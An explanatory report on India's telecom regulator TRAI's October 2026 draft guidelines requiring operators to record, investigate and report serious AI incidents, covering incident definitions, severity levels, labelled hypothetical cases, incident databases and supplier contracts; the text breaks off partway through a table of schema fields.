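# Reporting serious AI incidents to India's telecom regulator under the draft guidelines of October 2026

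## The draft, the regulator and the operators it covers

On 30 October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), the industry's statutory regulator, proposed that telecom operators report serious incidents involving their artificial intelligence (AI) systems to it. An AI incident is broadly an event in which an AI system's failure, behaviour or misuse causes harm or disruption. Operators would have to record and investigate every incident and report those rated critical or high, the top two of four severity levels.

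The reporting duty is one provision of draft guidelines on how operators should use AI responsibly in their networks and services, and it is not yet binding. TRAI invited comments until 27 November 2026 and set no date for a final decision, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026).

There is no sign that TRAI extended the comment period or issued a final text, though the available evidence ends before the deadline. On 9 November, the list of releases on TRAI's website included the draft but no later notice about it. On 24 November, Rai (2026) still treated the text as a draft in *TRAI & AI*, a commentary for the legal news site Live Law. A late extension would not have been unusual. In April 2026, after requests from the industry, TRAI extended the time for comments on a consumer-protection amendment on the day they were due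 (TRAI, *Extension of last date to receive comments*, 2026).

### TRAI, the DoT and the entities covered

India divides telecom oversight between TRAI and the Department of Telecommunications (DoT), which licenses operators and makes telecom security rules. In the first nine days of November 2026, TRAI's share of this work included amending its regulations on interconnection (the terms on which networks connect to one another) and on consumer complaints, releasing recommendations on satellite networks, and publishing mobile-quality tests from Mumbai and several rural districts.

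TRAI issues some of these instruments directly to operators. On 27 February 2026, it directed all mobile operators to share data from their AI spam filters within 30 days, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform* (2026). On licensing, however, TRAI only makes recommendations and the government decides, sometimes slowly. Several months after TRAI sent its recommendations on network authorisations, the DoT had not indicated its views, according to Mondaq's *The Authorisation Regime*. The legal force of "guidelines" addressed to operators is open to argument, because they are neither a regulation nor advice to the government.

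The draft covers licensed telecom service providers and entities authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand networks, if they use or plan to use AI. The obvious examples are Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL. They may hold their licences under either the Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

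The draft needs both laws because India is partway through changing how it licenses telecom companies. The Telecommunications Act 2023 introduces "authorisations" in place of the licences that the government granted under the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885. According to a TRAI response from August of that year (2025), section 3(6) of the new Act lets a company with an older licence, registration or permission continue under its old terms for the period they specify, or migrate to the new ones. The DoT published draft rules for the main telecom services in September 2025, and Storyboard18's *DoT issues draft rules for telecom services under new authorisation regime* (2025) reported that these would not override the existing licensing framework. Guidelines that named only the 2023 Act would therefore have missed any operator that stayed on its old licence.

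The draft's wording about establishing and expanding networks follows the 2023 Act's test for when a company needs a network authorisation, and it covers companies that have no subscribers. In its February 2025 proposals on such authorisations, TRAI (2025) asked the central government to create a separate one for infrastructure providers, which supply towers, duct space, rights of way and dark fibre (optical cable that the customer lights with its own equipment) to the companies that sell phone and internet service. Under the draft's wording, a tower company that held this authorisation and used AI to manage power at its sites would have the same duty to report as Jio or Airtel. The draft does not list equipment makers, but it covers their AI through the operators that buy it.

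### What AI does in Indian networks, and how it fails

Traffic management is probably the use where a single mistake would affect the most people. A model forecasts a sudden rise in mobile data in one area, and the operator allocates extra capacity there before the network gets congested. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) gives this as an example of a system that an operator might class as high-risk, because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service across an area. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) lists both incorrect recommendations and automated network changes as dangers. Unlike an automated change, a recommendation takes effect only if an engineer accepts it.

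Failures are less obvious in fault prediction, where a model looks for signs that equipment is about to break so that the operator can repair it before customers notice. If the model misses a failing part, the operator is no worse off than it would be without AI, unless it has cut back its routine inspections because it trusts the model. EconoTimes reports that TRAI lists biased results, deliberate attacks and shifts in model behaviour among the risks to network resilience. In fault prediction, such a shift could mean that a model grows less accurate as the operator changes the equipment around it. In September 2026, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, raised the related problem of dependence on AI. According to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), he asked whether services can continue when a function that relies on AI becomes unavailable, and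 warned against new single points of failure.

Lahoti told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that AI blocks hundreds of millions of spam calls a day, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026). The characteristic error is the false positive, in which the filter marks a legitimate caller as a spammer. TRAI's own rules have made that error more consequential. Under the February direction, operators must put their AI-generated spam data on a shared blockchain-based platform within hours, so one operator's mistaken flag can now reach the others the same day. Operators must also act against suspected spammers even if no customer has complained. After operators objected to earlier proposals, TRAI did not explicitly order them to block the numbers.

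Another TRAI proposal would go further. PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026) describes draft regulations under which people could lose their phone connections after an AI flag, again without any complaint. They could lose every connection in their name, including ones that had carried no spam. For repeat violations, Telangana Today (2026) reports that the caller's operator would check the subscriber's identity in person within five days. After a further breach, all operators would cut the subscriber off for a year and block the devices used for the same period. The in-person check offers some protection, but it does not test whether the model was right about the calls, only who the subscriber is. Because a false flag causes no outage, the person who has lost a phone line may well be the first to notice it. Lahoti has also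 warned about this kind of error and has said that automated risk classification needs suitable thresholds and a means of review.

These three uses place very different demands on a reporting rule because operators would discover failures in different ways. An operator's control room would see a traffic failure within minutes. The operator might discover that a fault predictor is weak only after a run of breakdowns, and might learn of a spam filter's mistakes only through complaints.

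### What else operators would have to do

The reporting duty depends on other duties that apply before an operator deploys an AI system. Each operator would need an internal AI policy, approved by its board or an equivalent body, and would have to review it at least once every financial year. The policy would classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk. According to EconoTimes, the criteria are a system's significance to networks and services, its financial and operational outcomes, and its potential effects on consumers.

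The risk class is a judgement about a system before it is used, and is separate from the severity level given to an incident afterwards. Kumar suggests that a chatbot for routine customer queries might fall into a lower risk class than a traffic manager. The chatbot could still cause serious harm, for instance by giving many customers wrong instructions during an emergency.

A designated officer would have to approve each AI system before the operator used it. The operator would also have to complete validation, conformity and impact assessments before deployment and before any later modification. Kumar describes these as checks that a system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably. They matter to reporting because they would leave a record of how the system was supposed to behave, and without that record it is hard to tell afterwards whether it failed. While the system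 ran, employees would watch for wrong decisions and step in. An AI Governance and Safety Committee under a senior executive would supervise the whole process.

Operators may find the provision on bought-in AI the hardest to comply with. According to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026), TRAI wants operators to be directly answerable for anything that goes wrong with the AI they use, including AI from vendors. An operator therefore could not decline to report an incident because the fault lay in a supplier's model. Much of the AI in Indian networks comes from outside suppliers. Free Press Journal mentions that Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into their network equipment, and Baburajan points out that the four large operators each work with several equipment suppliers, software developers and cloud providers. An operator might not be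 able to explain a fault in a supplier's AI, since the supplier may hold the evidence, so operators would have good reason to write access to it into their contracts. TRAI's draft does not estimate the cost of compliance.

### Where the draft came from

TRAI's formal work on AI began with a letter of 6 June 2019, in which the DoT asked for recommendations on AI and big data under the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018. TRAI published a consultation paper in August 2022, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's summary, *TRAI proposes AI framework for telecom sector*. It announced the finished recommendations on 20 July 2023 (TRAI, 2023).

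Those recommendations described an "urgent need" for a regulatory framework that would apply across sectors, Udayavani reported. TRAI also wanted the government to set up an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India immediately. The new authority would define principles of responsible AI and decide how they applied to particular uses according to risk. The proposal then made no visible progress. *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*, a trade report, cites TRAI's chairman as saying that the government was still considering it.

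In the meantime, the government produced a set of principles, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The document is dated November 2025, but the government gives its release as February 2026, the month of the AI Impact Summit. PIB, the government's press office, describes the guidelines as a "principle-based, techno-legal approach" built on seven guiding *sutras*, or maxims. They name new institutions, including an AI Governance Group, a Technology & Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute, but not the authority that TRAI had asked for. The last part of the *Guidelines* contains practical guidance for industry and regulators, which TRAI could apply in its own sector.

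TRAI drew up the October draft to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines, according to the official statement that the news agency IANS reported in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The draft keeps one idea from 2023, that duties should vary with the risk of the use, and applies it to a single industry under an existing regulator. This is much less ambitious and more practical than setting up a national authority.

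TRAI and Lahoti had already discussed AI publicly that year. In January TRAI held an event on AI in telecommunication with the Software Technology Parks of India, a government technology body. Its subjects included policy considerations and implementation challenges (TRAI, 2026). At the February summit Lahoti called AI a foundational layer of future networks and linked the need for trust and accountability to the scale of AI's decisions. The emphasis in March was on benefits, and The Hitavada's *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced* (2026) quotes a list that includes self-optimising networks, predictive maintenance and better energy efficiency.

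On 14 September, at an event of the operators' association COAI, the chairman, Lahoti, said operators should carry out risk assessments, keep logs of AI decisions, test models before deployment and retain human oversight of high-impact systems. The draft followed within seven weeks and contains measures similar to all four. It seems to go further than the speech on oversight. Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi version of a report by the news agency PTI, describes human supervision of all AI systems, with no exception for low-risk systems.

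## Which AI failures would have to be reported

An operator would first have to decide whether a failure was an AI incident and, if so, whether its severity was critical, high, moderate or low. The operator would report critical and high incidents to TRAI, in a format and within a time that TRAI would prescribe, according to Free Press Journal. It would keep moderate and low ones only in its own database.

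A failure goes on record if it is judged to be an AI incident, and the level it is given determines whether it is reported to TRAI. TRAI has named the four levels but has not explained how to tell them apart, and it is unclear whether it has explained what an AI incident is.

### What counts as an AI incident

Press accounts of the draft do not quote a definition of "AI incident". EconoTimes, which describes the reporting duty in most detail, says it covers all AI incidents but does not define them. If the draft does define the term, that definition would override any other. Otherwise, operators could use either of two published definitions, and their choice would affect which failures they report.

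One comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The definition, which beSpacific reproduces in full, lists four kinds of harm:

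- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The other definition is specific to telecoms. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, proposed it as the legal basis for a reporting duty much like TRAI's. Agarwal works for the DoT, although the article gives the two researchers' personal views. Their definition covers any event, circumstance or malfunction involving AI in telecom networks or services, malicious or accidental, that leads directly or indirectly to one of these results:

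- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes"
- harm to individuals, property or the environment

The third item makes this definition much wider than the OECD's. Agarwal and Nene count a model's bias as an incident in itself, while the OECD's wording also requires the bias to harm someone in one of the listed ways. Their examples include an operator that varies its service by the brand of a customer's handset, and a voice-recognition system that misunderstands callers to a helpline. They argue that the OECD and EU definitions set too high a threshold for everyday telecom failures. That criticism fits the EU's definition of a serious incident better than the OECD's basic definition, which sets no minimum size for a disruption.

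A broad definition creates a lot of work when operators must investigate everything they record. "Unpredictable outcomes" could describe almost any mistake a model makes. Suppose that AI filters across the industry block 200 million calls a day, in line with the TRAI chairman's "hundreds of millions", and that only one block in 100,000 is wrong. The filters would still make 2,000 mistakes a day, too many to investigate individually. TRAI would need a rule for grouping errors, so that a faulty software update counted as one incident however many calls it stopped.

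A definition also needs to exclude harm unless something the AI did, or failed to do, contributed to it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, lists smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre. They do not consider the smog an AI incident because no AI application produced it. By the same reasoning, a fire in a server room would not be an AI incident just because the servers ran a traffic model.

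### Why the risk class does not settle the severity

A system's risk class and the severity of its incidents can easily point in opposite directions.

An operator might reasonably classify an AI tool that schedules software upgrades and restarts as low-risk, since it is an office aid that never handles a customer's call. But Agarwal and Nene list badly timed upgrades and reboots among plausible incidents, and the result would be severe if the tool restarted core equipment across several states on a festival evening. The traffic manager, Kumar's example of a high-risk system, can fail harmlessly. If it sent spare capacity to the wrong cell for ten minutes at three in the morning, probably no customer would notice.

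A reporting rule based on risk class would not cover the restart but would cover the misplaced capacity. Agarwal and Nene recommend something close to such a rule, in which operators would have to report "high-risk incidents" as defined by new risk classifications. TRAI's draft avoids the problem by using a separate scale for incidents.

A system's risk class could still affect which failures are reported to TRAI, because operators will presumably monitor high-risk systems more closely and so find more of their failures. A severe incident in a system classed as low-risk is good evidence that the operator misclassified the system, and the operator could correct the class when it next reviews its AI policy.

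### Four levels without criteria

Free Press Journal reported on 31 October 2026 that TRAI had not yet defined the criteria for the four levels. The other detailed accounts are consistent with this. EconoTimes gives the reporting threshold but no test for whether an incident meets it, and Jagran only names the levels. Jagran's Hindi labels for the top two levels translate as "extremely serious" and "serious", which suggests that "critical" describes how serious the incident is, not whether it involved a critical part of the network, though a news agency's translation is weak evidence.

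Agarwal and Nene's schema paper contains the nearest thing to a ready-made Indian severity scale. An incident schema is a fixed list of fields and permitted values for describing incidents, so that people can compare the records. Their schema includes a severity field, which they define as the incident's "level of impact or seriousness". They illustrate each level with examples but give no numbers.

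| Severity level | Examples in Agarwal and Nene's schema | Report to TRAI under the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Major nationwide outages, complete system failures | Yes |
| High | Significant disruptions, major service degradation | Yes |
| Moderate | Regional outages, partial service degradation | No |
| Low | Minor interruptions, brief service slowdowns | No |

The levels have the same names as TRAI's, so TRAI may have taken them from this work, although many industries use similar labels. The schema also has some official backing. The paper lists Agarwal's employer as the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the DoT's technical standards body. In a gazette notification of 17 April, the Government of India (2026) adopted a TEC document on the schema and taxonomy of an AI incident database as an official standard under the Telecommunications Act. If that standard keeps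 the paper's severity levels, TRAI could refer to it. TRAI would have to do so expressly, because the notification lists the document as a standard for telecom equipment, which does not by itself establish how operators should grade incidents for TRAI.

The scale is ambiguous because it mixes two measurements. "Nationwide" and "regional" describe how far an outage spreads, while "significant" and "partial" describe how badly it affects people. A total loss of service in one large city is both regional and significant, so an operator could defend rating it either moderate or high, and only a high rating leads to a report.

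The OECD classifies events differently, by whether harm has occurred and how severe it is. Events that cause harm are AI incidents, serious AI incidents or AI disasters, while those that could cause harm are hazards or serious hazards. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* defines a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". These categories do not correspond neatly to TRAI's four levels. TRAI might require reporting from serious incidents upward, but it would still have to decide what separates high from critical.

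Other Indian bodies have also included severity in their plans for AI incidents. The TEC's proposed reporting guidelines would have companies state the "severity of harm", according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has a simpler approach for finance. On the sample incident form in RBI (2025), an officer ticks low, moderate or high for the estimated impact. The form is quick to complete but relies heavily on the officer's judgement.

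### Three invented cases

The three cases below are invented, to test how the scales would work in practice.

| Invented case | Likely risk class | Level on Agarwal and Nene's scale | OECD category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An energy-saving controller switches off cells and cuts service to 400,000 subscribers for five hours | High | Moderate or high | Incident, and doubtful as a serious incident |
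| A spam filter blocks 20,000 legitimate numbers for two days | Medium or high | Moderate or low | Incident if the block caused a listed harm |
| A chatbot misstates a tariff to 50 customers | Low | Low | Probably not an incident |

**The energy-saving controller.** Baburajan mentions energy optimisation in radio networks as one use of AI. Such a controller saves power by switching off cells when it predicts little traffic. Suppose it predicts wrongly and cuts off 400,000 people. India has more than a billion subscribers, so the outage affects fewer than one in 2,500 of them and is clearly not nationwide. If it counts as a "regional outage", it is rated moderate and the operator does not report it to TRAI, but if it counts as a "significant disruption", it is rated high and must be reported. It would be odd for a national regulator never to learn of an AI failure this large, yet one fair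 reading of the scale leads to that result.

The outage is an incident under the OECD's definition if the radio network counts as critical infrastructure. It is harder to say whether it is a serious incident. The EU's AI Act, which lists similar harms, requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure, and this one ended after five hours. The answer could be different if someone had died because they couldn't call an ambulance. The OECD's definition includes harm to health, whereas the examples in Agarwal and Nene's severity scale are all about service.

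In the spam filter case, calls from 20,000 numbers do not get through, though the network works perfectly. The closest match on the scale is "partial service degradation", which is moderate. An operator could argue for low by considering its whole customer base. Neither rating would lead to a report.

This understates the loss. The energy controller left 400,000 subscribers without service for five hours each, a total of 2 million hours. The filter blocked outgoing calls for 20,000 people for 48 hours each, a total of 960,000 hours, which is nearly half as much spread over a twentieth as many people. For a clinic or a delivery driver, two days without outgoing calls is much worse than an evening without signal.

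The OECD's test gives a less predictable result. The filter has not disrupted the infrastructure, so someone would have to show a different harm, such as lost income or a patient who missed an urgent call. Agarwal and Nene's telecom definition would cover the case, since they mention an anti-spam system accidentally blocking legitimate messages as a problem of fairness and service quality. The case would therefore be recorded, but under their severity scale it would probably not be reported to TRAI.

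The chatbot's fifty wrong answers about a price are a low-severity incident at most. No service stopped or slowed, so even "minor interruptions" is a poor fit. Under the OECD's definition, customers who paid too much might claim a small harm to property, but there was no harm if they noticed the mistake before buying. Agarwal and Nene's full definition would probably include the case as an unpredictable outcome in an automated process. The narrower definition in their article's introduction is limited to critical telecom infrastructure and would probably exclude a tariff chatbot.

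Now suppose the chatbot gave five million customers the wrong price. The financial harm could be large, but a scale based on outages would still not capture it, because every call and data session worked normally.

TRAI could base a better scale on its existing criteria for risk classes, which cover money and consumers as well as the network. If it applied them to an incident's actual effects and set the level by the worst one, the blocked numbers and the five million wrong prices could both qualify as high.

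### Near misses and slow harms

Suppose an engineer had seen the energy controller's plan and cancelled it a minute before it took effect. Nobody would have lost service, so the event would have no level on a scale of actual outages. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a hazard, possibly a serious one. The DoT's telecom cyber-security rules already cover events with a "real or potential risk", so a duty to report near misses would not be new to Indian operators.

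TRAI has good reason to want reports of near misses. When an employee steps in successfully, as the draft's rules on human supervision intend, an incident becomes a near miss. If TRAI heard only about actual harm, it would learn less about the models' mistakes as supervision improved. But engineers may override automated suggestions many times a day, and a duty to report every override would make the important cases hard to find. TRAI could limit the duty to near misses that would clearly have been critical if nobody had intervened. Operators would then have to estimate what would have happened, so disputes would be likely.

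Slow harms pose a different problem, because there may be no event to notice. Agarwal and Nene cite an example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group for radio networks. A model learns to steer radio beams towards users, but its training data come mainly from people moving along one diagonal path across a square area. The operator tests the model on data with the same bias, and it seems to work. In real use, people elsewhere in the square get worse service, which the standard tests do not show. Agarwal and Nene also cite Ericsson's warning that past investment can have a similar effect. Areas with better infrastructure produce different usage data, and a model trained on those data may serve poorer or rural districts badly.

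Agarwal and Nene say that failures of this kind gradually reduce trust and resilience, and that operators must track them. But most would fall below the reporting threshold on their severity scale. If a biased model slowed a rural district's data for a year, that would count as "partial service degradation", which is rated moderate. The operator could rate it "major" but would not have to, and there would be no outage to make it consider the higher rating.

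An operator that never compares service between districts would not find this kind of bias, so TRAI would get few reports of it unless it also required such comparisons. TRAI could also count duration towards severity, so that a modest loss of quality reached the high level if it lasted long enough. Operators would then have to regrade incidents as they developed. For example, a model that is gradually losing accuracy might deserve a low rating in January and a high one by June.

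### Proving that AI was the cause

Complex models can be so opaque that, as Agarwal and Nene put it, "it may be impossible to determine precisely why" a model made a particular biased decision. If operators had to explain the decision before reporting it, some incidents would never be reported.

But a reporting duty does not need that explanation. It is often much easier to establish whether an AI system contributed to a failure than why it behaved as it did. The command logs could show within hours that the energy controller had switched off the cells, while finding out why it predicted so little traffic might take months. The RBI's sample form allows for this with a space for a "preliminary root cause", where the officer describes what the institution suspects.

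Omissions are harder to classify. If a fault predictor overlooks a failing part and the part then brings down a mast, the hardware caused the outage and the AI failed to prevent it. Agarwal and Nene would include such cases, and list missed hardware faults among their examples. An operator could object that the mast would have failed without AI too, but that is a fair point only if the operator had kept up its routine inspections.

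Both published definitions include harm that is indirectly linked to AI. If TRAI required proof that AI was the main cause, the operators with the poorest logs would have the fewest incidents to report. Requiring a report whenever an operator reasonably suspects that AI was involved would avoid rewarding poor logging, though some reported incidents would turn out to have nothing to do with AI.

### Operators grading their own incidents

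No outside check on the severity level appears in the press accounts, so the operator would apparently rate the severity of its own failures. Its internal AI Governance and Safety Committee would be an obvious choice to assign the ratings, but the committee also supervises the operator's AI, so a critical rating would reflect badly on its own work.

According to Agarwal and Nene, organisations avoid reporting because they fear damage to their reputation and action by the regulator, and because staff worry that a report will look like an admission of incompetence. The researchers think the worry about reputation is often stronger with AI because the public pays so much attention to its failures. Under TRAI's draft, all these pressures would affect whether an incident is rated moderate or high.

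An operator could stay below the reporting threshold without lying. In the case of the energy controller, it could defensibly classify the failure as a "regional outage" rather than a "significant disruption". If one operator graded incidents strictly and its rival graded them leniently, TRAI's figures would make the stricter company look less safe.

The draft includes a partial check on how operators rate incidents. They would have to keep a separate database of reports of AI-related harm to users. If it held thousands of complaints about blocked numbers while the incident database showed a single low-severity event, the mismatch would be hard to explain, but TRAI would see it only by comparing the two. TRAI could also ask operators for the number of incidents at each severity level, or examine a sample of those rated moderate.

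### Whether TRAI should leave the criteria open

There is a reasonable case for waiting to set thresholds, because TRAI has so little evidence that any figure chosen now would be partly a guess. Agarwal and Nene found that existing public databases contain few telecom failures and depend largely on volunteers and news reports, which rarely cover what happens inside a network.

The draft also covers very different kinds of companies. A threshold of, say, 100,000 subscribers would suit Jio or Airtel but would make no sense for a tower company, which has no subscribers. Exact numbers also make it easier for companies to avoid reporting, for instance by treating one outage as two smaller ones. If TRAI keeps the criteria in a separate document, it may be able to revise them without reopening the guidelines.

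One argument against vague levels is that operators had until 27 November to comment on the duty without being able to know whether it would mean two reports a year or two hundred. Without shared criteria, TRAI would also be unable to compare the reports it received, and would find it hard to fault an operator for picking the more convenient level. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, by CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, recommends that India adopt standard definitions of AI incidents, risks and harms. It favours classifying harms along several dimensions, including type, severity, scope and source, which would help with a case like the spam filter's.

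The arguments for waiting are mostly about numerical thresholds, and TRAI could give operators a good deal of guidance without them. It could publish graded examples like the three above and name a few events that always count as high or critical, such as the loss of emergency calls or the wrongful disconnection of many subscribers. TRAI could set the thresholds after a year or so, when operators would have records of how often AI incidents happen and how large they usually are.

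## How an incident would be recorded, investigated and written up

Operators will have useful figures on AI incidents after a year only if their staff notice failures and record them properly. The press accounts only outline this part of the draft. Kumar describes the monitoring and the committee's tasks, EconoTimes describes the duty to record and investigate every incident, and Free Press Journal describes the report to TRAI. None gives the order of the steps, so the sequence below is an inference.

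| Step | What the draft would require | What the press accounts leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Employees monitor AI systems and step in when a system makes a wrong decision | How closely they must watch, and with what tools |
| Record | The operator records every AI incident | Who makes the entry, and how soon |
| Investigation | The operator investigates every AI incident, whatever its severity | How thorough the investigation must be, and who leads it |
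| Committee review | The AI Governance and Safety Committee reviews AI systems at least once every financial year and identifies risks | Whether it must look at individual incidents |
| Correction | The committee ensures corrective action where necessary | How quickly, and who checks that the fix works |
| Report | The operator reports critical and high incidents to TRAI | The format and the deadline |

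### From the failure to the report

The open points matter more than they might seem to, as adding some invented details to the energy-saving controller case shows. At five on a Saturday afternoon, the controller switches off cells across a district and 400,000 subscribers lose service. A control room would normally see an outage of this size within minutes, but no alarm sounds because the screens show the cells as asleep to save power, which is normal. Customers complain through the operator's app on their home Wi-Fi, or on borrowed phones. At half past eight, a call-centre supervisor notices that most of the complaints come from one district and rings the control room. An engineer disables the controller and wakes the cells, and by ten everyone has service again.

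The employees watching the network did what the draft would require, but they could not tell whether a sleeping cell should have been awake. The screens would have needed to compare each sleeping cell with the traffic it usually carried at that hour. The Pioneer reported that in September Lahoti told operators to prepare for automated decisions that go wrong and asked whether they could override one quickly. In this incident, the override took an hour and a half, even after the control room knew where to look.

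Next, someone has to record the incident as an AI incident. Control rooms already open a ticket for each network fault, and an engineer could easily close this one as "cells restored" without mentioning the AI system. Agarwal and Nene list several reasons why staff fail to report AI incidents, including a lack of people trained to assess them, competing priorities and a feeling that reporting is futile. An operator could reduce the effort by having its ticketing software check whether an AI system had sent commands to the affected equipment shortly before the fault. That check would find the controller but miss an AI system that should have acted and did not, such as a fault predictor that did not flag a failing part, so engineers would still have to consider those cases.

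The controller case suggests why the duty to investigate every incident could be worthwhile, even for the moderate and low ones that never go to TRAI. Suppose the operator had been upgrading its base station software in stages, and each upgraded station stopped sending traffic counts. The controller treated a missing count as zero traffic. Three times in the weeks before the outage, it had put a single busy cell to sleep for a few minutes, and each time the incident was rated low. A competent investigation of any of the three would probably have found the fault before the upgrade reached the whole district.

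No operator can hold a full inquiry into every small error, and the press accounts mention no minimum. For a low-severity incident, it might be enough to establish which system acted and whether it had done the same thing before. A serious incident needs an investigator who was not closely involved with the system. The designated officer who approved the controller would be a poor choice, because the investigation might find that the approval was a mistake.

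The committee's role is the least clear. Kumar reports that each operator would set it up with the approval of its board or an equivalent body, and that it would review the performance of AI systems. An annual review would be far too slow for incidents, because a failure in April, when India's financial year begins, could wait until the following March. To ensure corrective action, the committee would need to hear about failures sooner. It would probably have to meet soon after any serious incident and review minor ones in batches, grouped by system so that repeated faults stood out.

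The draft calls for validation, conformity and impact assessments before an operator modifies an AI system, so a repaired controller could not go straight back into use. The operator could leave it off in the meantime and pay for the extra electricity. Leaving a faulty spam filter off would be much harder, because the spam would get through. The quickest remedy would be to go back to the previous version, but it is unclear whether that counts as a modification. TRAI could sensibly exempt a return to a version the operator had already assessed, provided little around it had changed.

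The report to TRAI comes last in the table, but an operator might have to send it well before the investigation ends. That depends on the deadline, which TRAI has not set.

### The two databases

The draft calls for one database of AI incidents and another of reports of AI-related harm to telecom users, including how each report was resolved. Each operator would probably keep its own databases. Free Press Journal says operators would need them, and EconoTimes lists record-keeping among the operators' tasks. EconoTimes also calls both databases "central", which most likely means central within each company rather than run by TRAI or another national body. Airtel, for instance, would then have one record of AI incidents instead of several across its departments.

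Agarwal and Nene had proposed a national repository run by an existing body such as the TEC or TRAI. Under the draft, each operator would instead keep its own incident database, and TRAI would routinely receive only the serious cases. This makes a common set of fields more important. If one operator logs a "cell outage" and another logs the same kind of failure as an "energy optimisation error", nobody will be able to count them together.

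According to Free Press Journal, the databases must support the investigation, mitigation and resolution of problems. They would probably need to show staff which cases were still open and what the operator had done about each, as well as list past failures.

The database of consumer harm could reveal incidents that monitoring had missed, as the complaints did on the Saturday evening. It would be even more useful in a case like the spam filter that blocked 20,000 legitimate numbers for two days, because that failure caused no outage. If one in a hundred of those customers complained, the operator would receive 200 complaints. Filed under a heading such as "cannot make calls", they would be lost among complaints about broken handsets and unpaid bills. But if staff checked the complainants' numbers against the filter's list of blocked callers, a few matches would be enough to make them suspect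 the filter, and the dates of the blocks might lead them to a particular software update.

This works only if the complaints get into the database. A customer whose calls fail has no reason to suspect an AI filter and will complain about the network. If the operator recorded only complaints that mentioned AI, the database would contain many about chatbots and almost none about filters or traffic managers. Agarwal and Nene recommend that regulations also make it easier for affected customers to report AI incidents voluntarily. That would help when customers know they are dealing with AI. In other cases, the operator would have to check its ordinary complaints for an AI cause.

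The two databases would also need to be linked. One incident can produce thousands of complaints, and many complaints that look suspicious will turn out to have nothing to do with AI. If each complaint record included the number of the incident that caused it, the operator could count the people harmed and see which complaints were still unexplained. The board-approved AI policy would be a good place to set this out, since it must cover the handling of consumer grievances, according to Free Press Journal.

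Companies without subscribers would have little to record in the second database. If a tower company's AI cut the power at a site, customers would complain to Jio or Airtel, and the tower company might never hear from them. The press accounts mention no duty to pass such complaints on, so the companies would have to cover this in their contracts.

### When the AI comes from a supplier

If the energy-saving controller came from a supplier, the operator would still be accountable for its AI. The operator's own logs would show the commands that reached the base stations, but they might not show what data the model had received or how much traffic it had forecast. Without those records, the operator could not tell whether the model had processed good data incorrectly or had never received good data.

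The two companies would probably disagree about the cause. The supplier could point out that the operator's upgrade had stopped the traffic counts, and the operator could reply that a well-designed controller would leave a cell on when it had no data. Both would be right, and an ordinary service-level agreement would not settle the dispute. Such agreements set targets for things like availability, and the controller was available all evening. Agarwal and Nene argue more generally that these agreements were not designed for the scale, opacity and autonomy of AI systems.

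A contract could give the operator most of what it needs. It would have to oblige the supplier to:

- keep a log of each decision, with the time, the model version, the data received and the forecast, for long enough to investigate slow harms as well as sudden ones
- give notice of every update, and let the operator refuse or reverse it
- preserve the version that failed, with its settings, so that investigators can run the same data through it again
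- hand over its test results and a description of the training data
- provide engineers within a fixed number of hours, including at weekends
- let the operator pass this material to TRAI despite any confidentiality clause
- warn the operator when another customer has had the same fault
- impose the same terms on its own subcontractors

An operator that must assess a system before modifying it cannot comply if the supplier updates the model remotely without notice.

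Suppliers would have good reason to object to sharing detailed logs, which can reveal how a model works and, if they come from a shared cloud service, may contain other customers' data. A supplier might offer to investigate the failure itself and share only the findings, but then the company with the most to lose would decide what went wrong. An outside engineer, bound by confidentiality, could examine the logs for both sides. Jio or Airtel could probably insist on this. A small company that buys a standard product would have to accept the terms on offer, though it would have the same duty to TRAI.

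Agarwal and Nene suggest two measures that would not depend on each operator's bargaining power. One is to give suppliers incentives to report incidents voluntarily, possibly including protection from liability for reports made in good faith. The other is to add tests of AI fairness and robustness to India's mandatory testing and certification of telecom equipment, which focuses on matters such as electromagnetic interference, safety and security. If certification also required equipment to export its decision logs in a readable form, every operator would benefit, but only as it replaced its older equipment.

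### What the report would contain

Press accounts of the draft mention no attached form or list of fields, so TRAI has probably not yet written the format it would prescribe. It could borrow fields from several existing lists.

The most detailed Indian schema for recording incidents is the one Agarwal and Nene published in January 2025, which is also the source of the severity examples discussed earlier. They reviewed the fields in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and found the two incompatible. Their schema has 30 fields.

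| Group | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| The incident | ID, title, summary of up to 250 words, date, location, issues, severity, causes, link to a description or news article |
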